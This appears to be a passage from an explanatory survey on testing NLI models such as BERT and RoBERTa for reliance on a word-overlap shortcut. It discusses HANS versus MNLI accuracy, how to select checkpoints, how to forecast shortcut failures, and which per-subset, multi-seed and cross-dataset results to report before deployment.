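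An obvious rule for estimating HANS accuracy, selecting MNLI pairs with full word overlap, can give an overestimate because 89% of those pairs are entailments, compared with half of the pairs in HANS. A model that gets 99% of the entailments and 12% of the other pairs right would have an estimated accuracy of 0.89 × 99 + 0.11 × 12 ≈ 89%, but its accuracy on the balanced HANS set would be 55.5%. Better rules would have to separate pairs by syntax, but MNLI has very few examples of some constructions to reweight.

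### Why the best MNLI checkpoint may be the wrong one

When researchers save several versions of a model during training, they usually keep the one with the highest ID accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* explains how this can discard the best OOD model. In its theoretical example, some features predict the answer everywhere, while others predict it reliably only in the training distribution. Adding one of the unreliable features to a linear model lowers the ID loss but can raise the OOD loss. When it does, choosing the model with the lower ID loss rejects the one that performs better OOD.

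In the main experiment, which used the tissue slides, the researchers retrained the final layer of each of ten pretrained networks for one to ten epochs with ten random seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. As the number of epochs changed, ID and OOD accuracy often moved in opposite directions. This pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and combined all ten networks. Studies that keep only the models with the best ID accuracy can therefore miss the trade-off.

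The paper cites the varying HANS scores of the 100 BERT models as a related case. These models better fit another pattern in the paper, in which in-distribution accuracy is nearly constant and out-of-distribution accuracy varies widely. A model that stops following the strict shortcut gains at most 0.2 points on MNLI, while the standard error of an MNLI development score is almost 0.4 points. MNLI accuracy is therefore almost no help in choosing between checkpoints, though it doesn't systematically favour the wrong one.

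MNLI accuracy can favour the wrong model when reducing shortcut use lowers it. The product of experts in *Learning from others' mistakes* lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 81.2%, so anyone choosing by MNLI accuracy would have rejected the version that relied less on the shortcut. More training data can also hurt HANS performance. Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on easy MNLI pairs, then on increasing amounts of pairs it had found hard. With about 25% of the training data, it did well on both MNLI and HANS, but adding another 13% made it lose its HANS performance. They found no sample that let BERT-base do well on both.

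The alternative is to choose checkpoints using part of the challenge set. For BERT-base, Zhou and colleagues gained almost three points on the rest of HANS this way. A stricter evaluation would put different templates in the two parts, so that the choice doesn't simply favor checkpoints that do well on the templates used to select them.

### Predicting the rise before it happens

Forecasting shortcut failures in a model that doesn't exist yet requires a quantity that changes while HANS accuracy is still flat. Wu and Lo's method for predicting emergent abilities, which extrapolates performance on easy and hard questions separately, seems well suited to HANS because the test already has an easy half and a hard half.

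A simple linear extrapolation from small models fails, however. Straight lines through Bandel and colleagues' lexical overlap scores for BERT-tiny, BERT-mini and BERT-medium after one epoch predict that a model with RoBERTa-large's MNLI accuracy would score 77% on the entailed pairs and 20% on the non-entailed ones, for a balanced accuracy of 48%. RoBERTa-large reached 90.6%. The small models were mostly becoming less inclined to answer "entailment", and this trend doesn't predict when a model will learn to distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs. Wu and Lo fit curves to a continuous score, which might work better but would require the models' probabilities on HANS.

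The number of counterexamples a model needs might be a better leading indicator, because it could fall a long way while ordinary HANS accuracy stayed at 50%. In Min and colleagues' 2020 experiment, about 100 added subject-object swaps brought BERT-base to just over 50% on the corresponding non-entailment pairs. Researchers could measure how many added swaps each small BERT needs to reach the same level. If that number falls steadily as models get larger, they could extrapolate to the size at which MNLI's own counterexamples are enough.

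This would take dozens of fine-tuning runs, and the trend might change suddenly. It would also cover only one construction. BERT-base learned little about passives from swaps, so a forecast for swaps could be too optimistic for the rest of HANS.

### What to measure before deployment

The most reliable approach for an existing model is still to test it on labelled pairs that contradict the suspected shortcut. Reporting accuracy on both the entailment and non-entailment halves is essential. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports gains on the non-entailment half but losses of 13 to 28 points on the three entailment groups. Reporting only non-entailment accuracy would have hidden those losses.

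Scores for each type of HANS pair matter too. The two small models in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* failed only on constituent pairs, scoring at least 81% on lexical overlap pairs and 85% on subsequence pairs. Constituent pairs made up more than half of the 300 HANS pairs in that test, compared with a third of the full set, so its overall scores aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

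Judging a training method requires runs with several seeds. BERT-base's accuracy on non-entailment lexical overlap pairs has a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, so even an average over five runs has a standard error of about 5 points. For deployment, the evaluator needs to test the exact checkpoint that people will use, because it can score well below the average.

Testing on one challenge set is not enough, because results often don't carry over to others. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned these two models on 128 SNLI examples. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs, and chance is 50% throughout.

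| Model | SNLI (ID) | HANS | PAWS | SciTail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 58.8 | 49.7 | 76.8 |
| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 56.9 |

The model with the higher SNLI accuracy is at chance on PAWS but 20 points ahead on SciTail. The difference between the two models on HANS is well within the variation between runs. If an evaluator used only one of these sets, their conclusion about which model generalises better would depend on which set they chose.

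The test should also include the kind of noise the model will encounter in use. Bhargava and colleagues inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced characters in 30% of the content words in MNLI training pairs that were hard for the models. RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose by 12 to 20 points on entailments and fell by 8 to 18 points on contradictions, and BERT-base's accuracy changed in the same directions. This shift towards "entailment" might seem surprising, because the noise reduces exact word matches. The researchers suggest that the models relied on the remaining overlap when they couldn't recognise subtler patterns. RoBERTa-base scores above 70% on HANS, so a fairly good score on clean sentences doesn't rule out a bias towards "entailment" on noisy ones.
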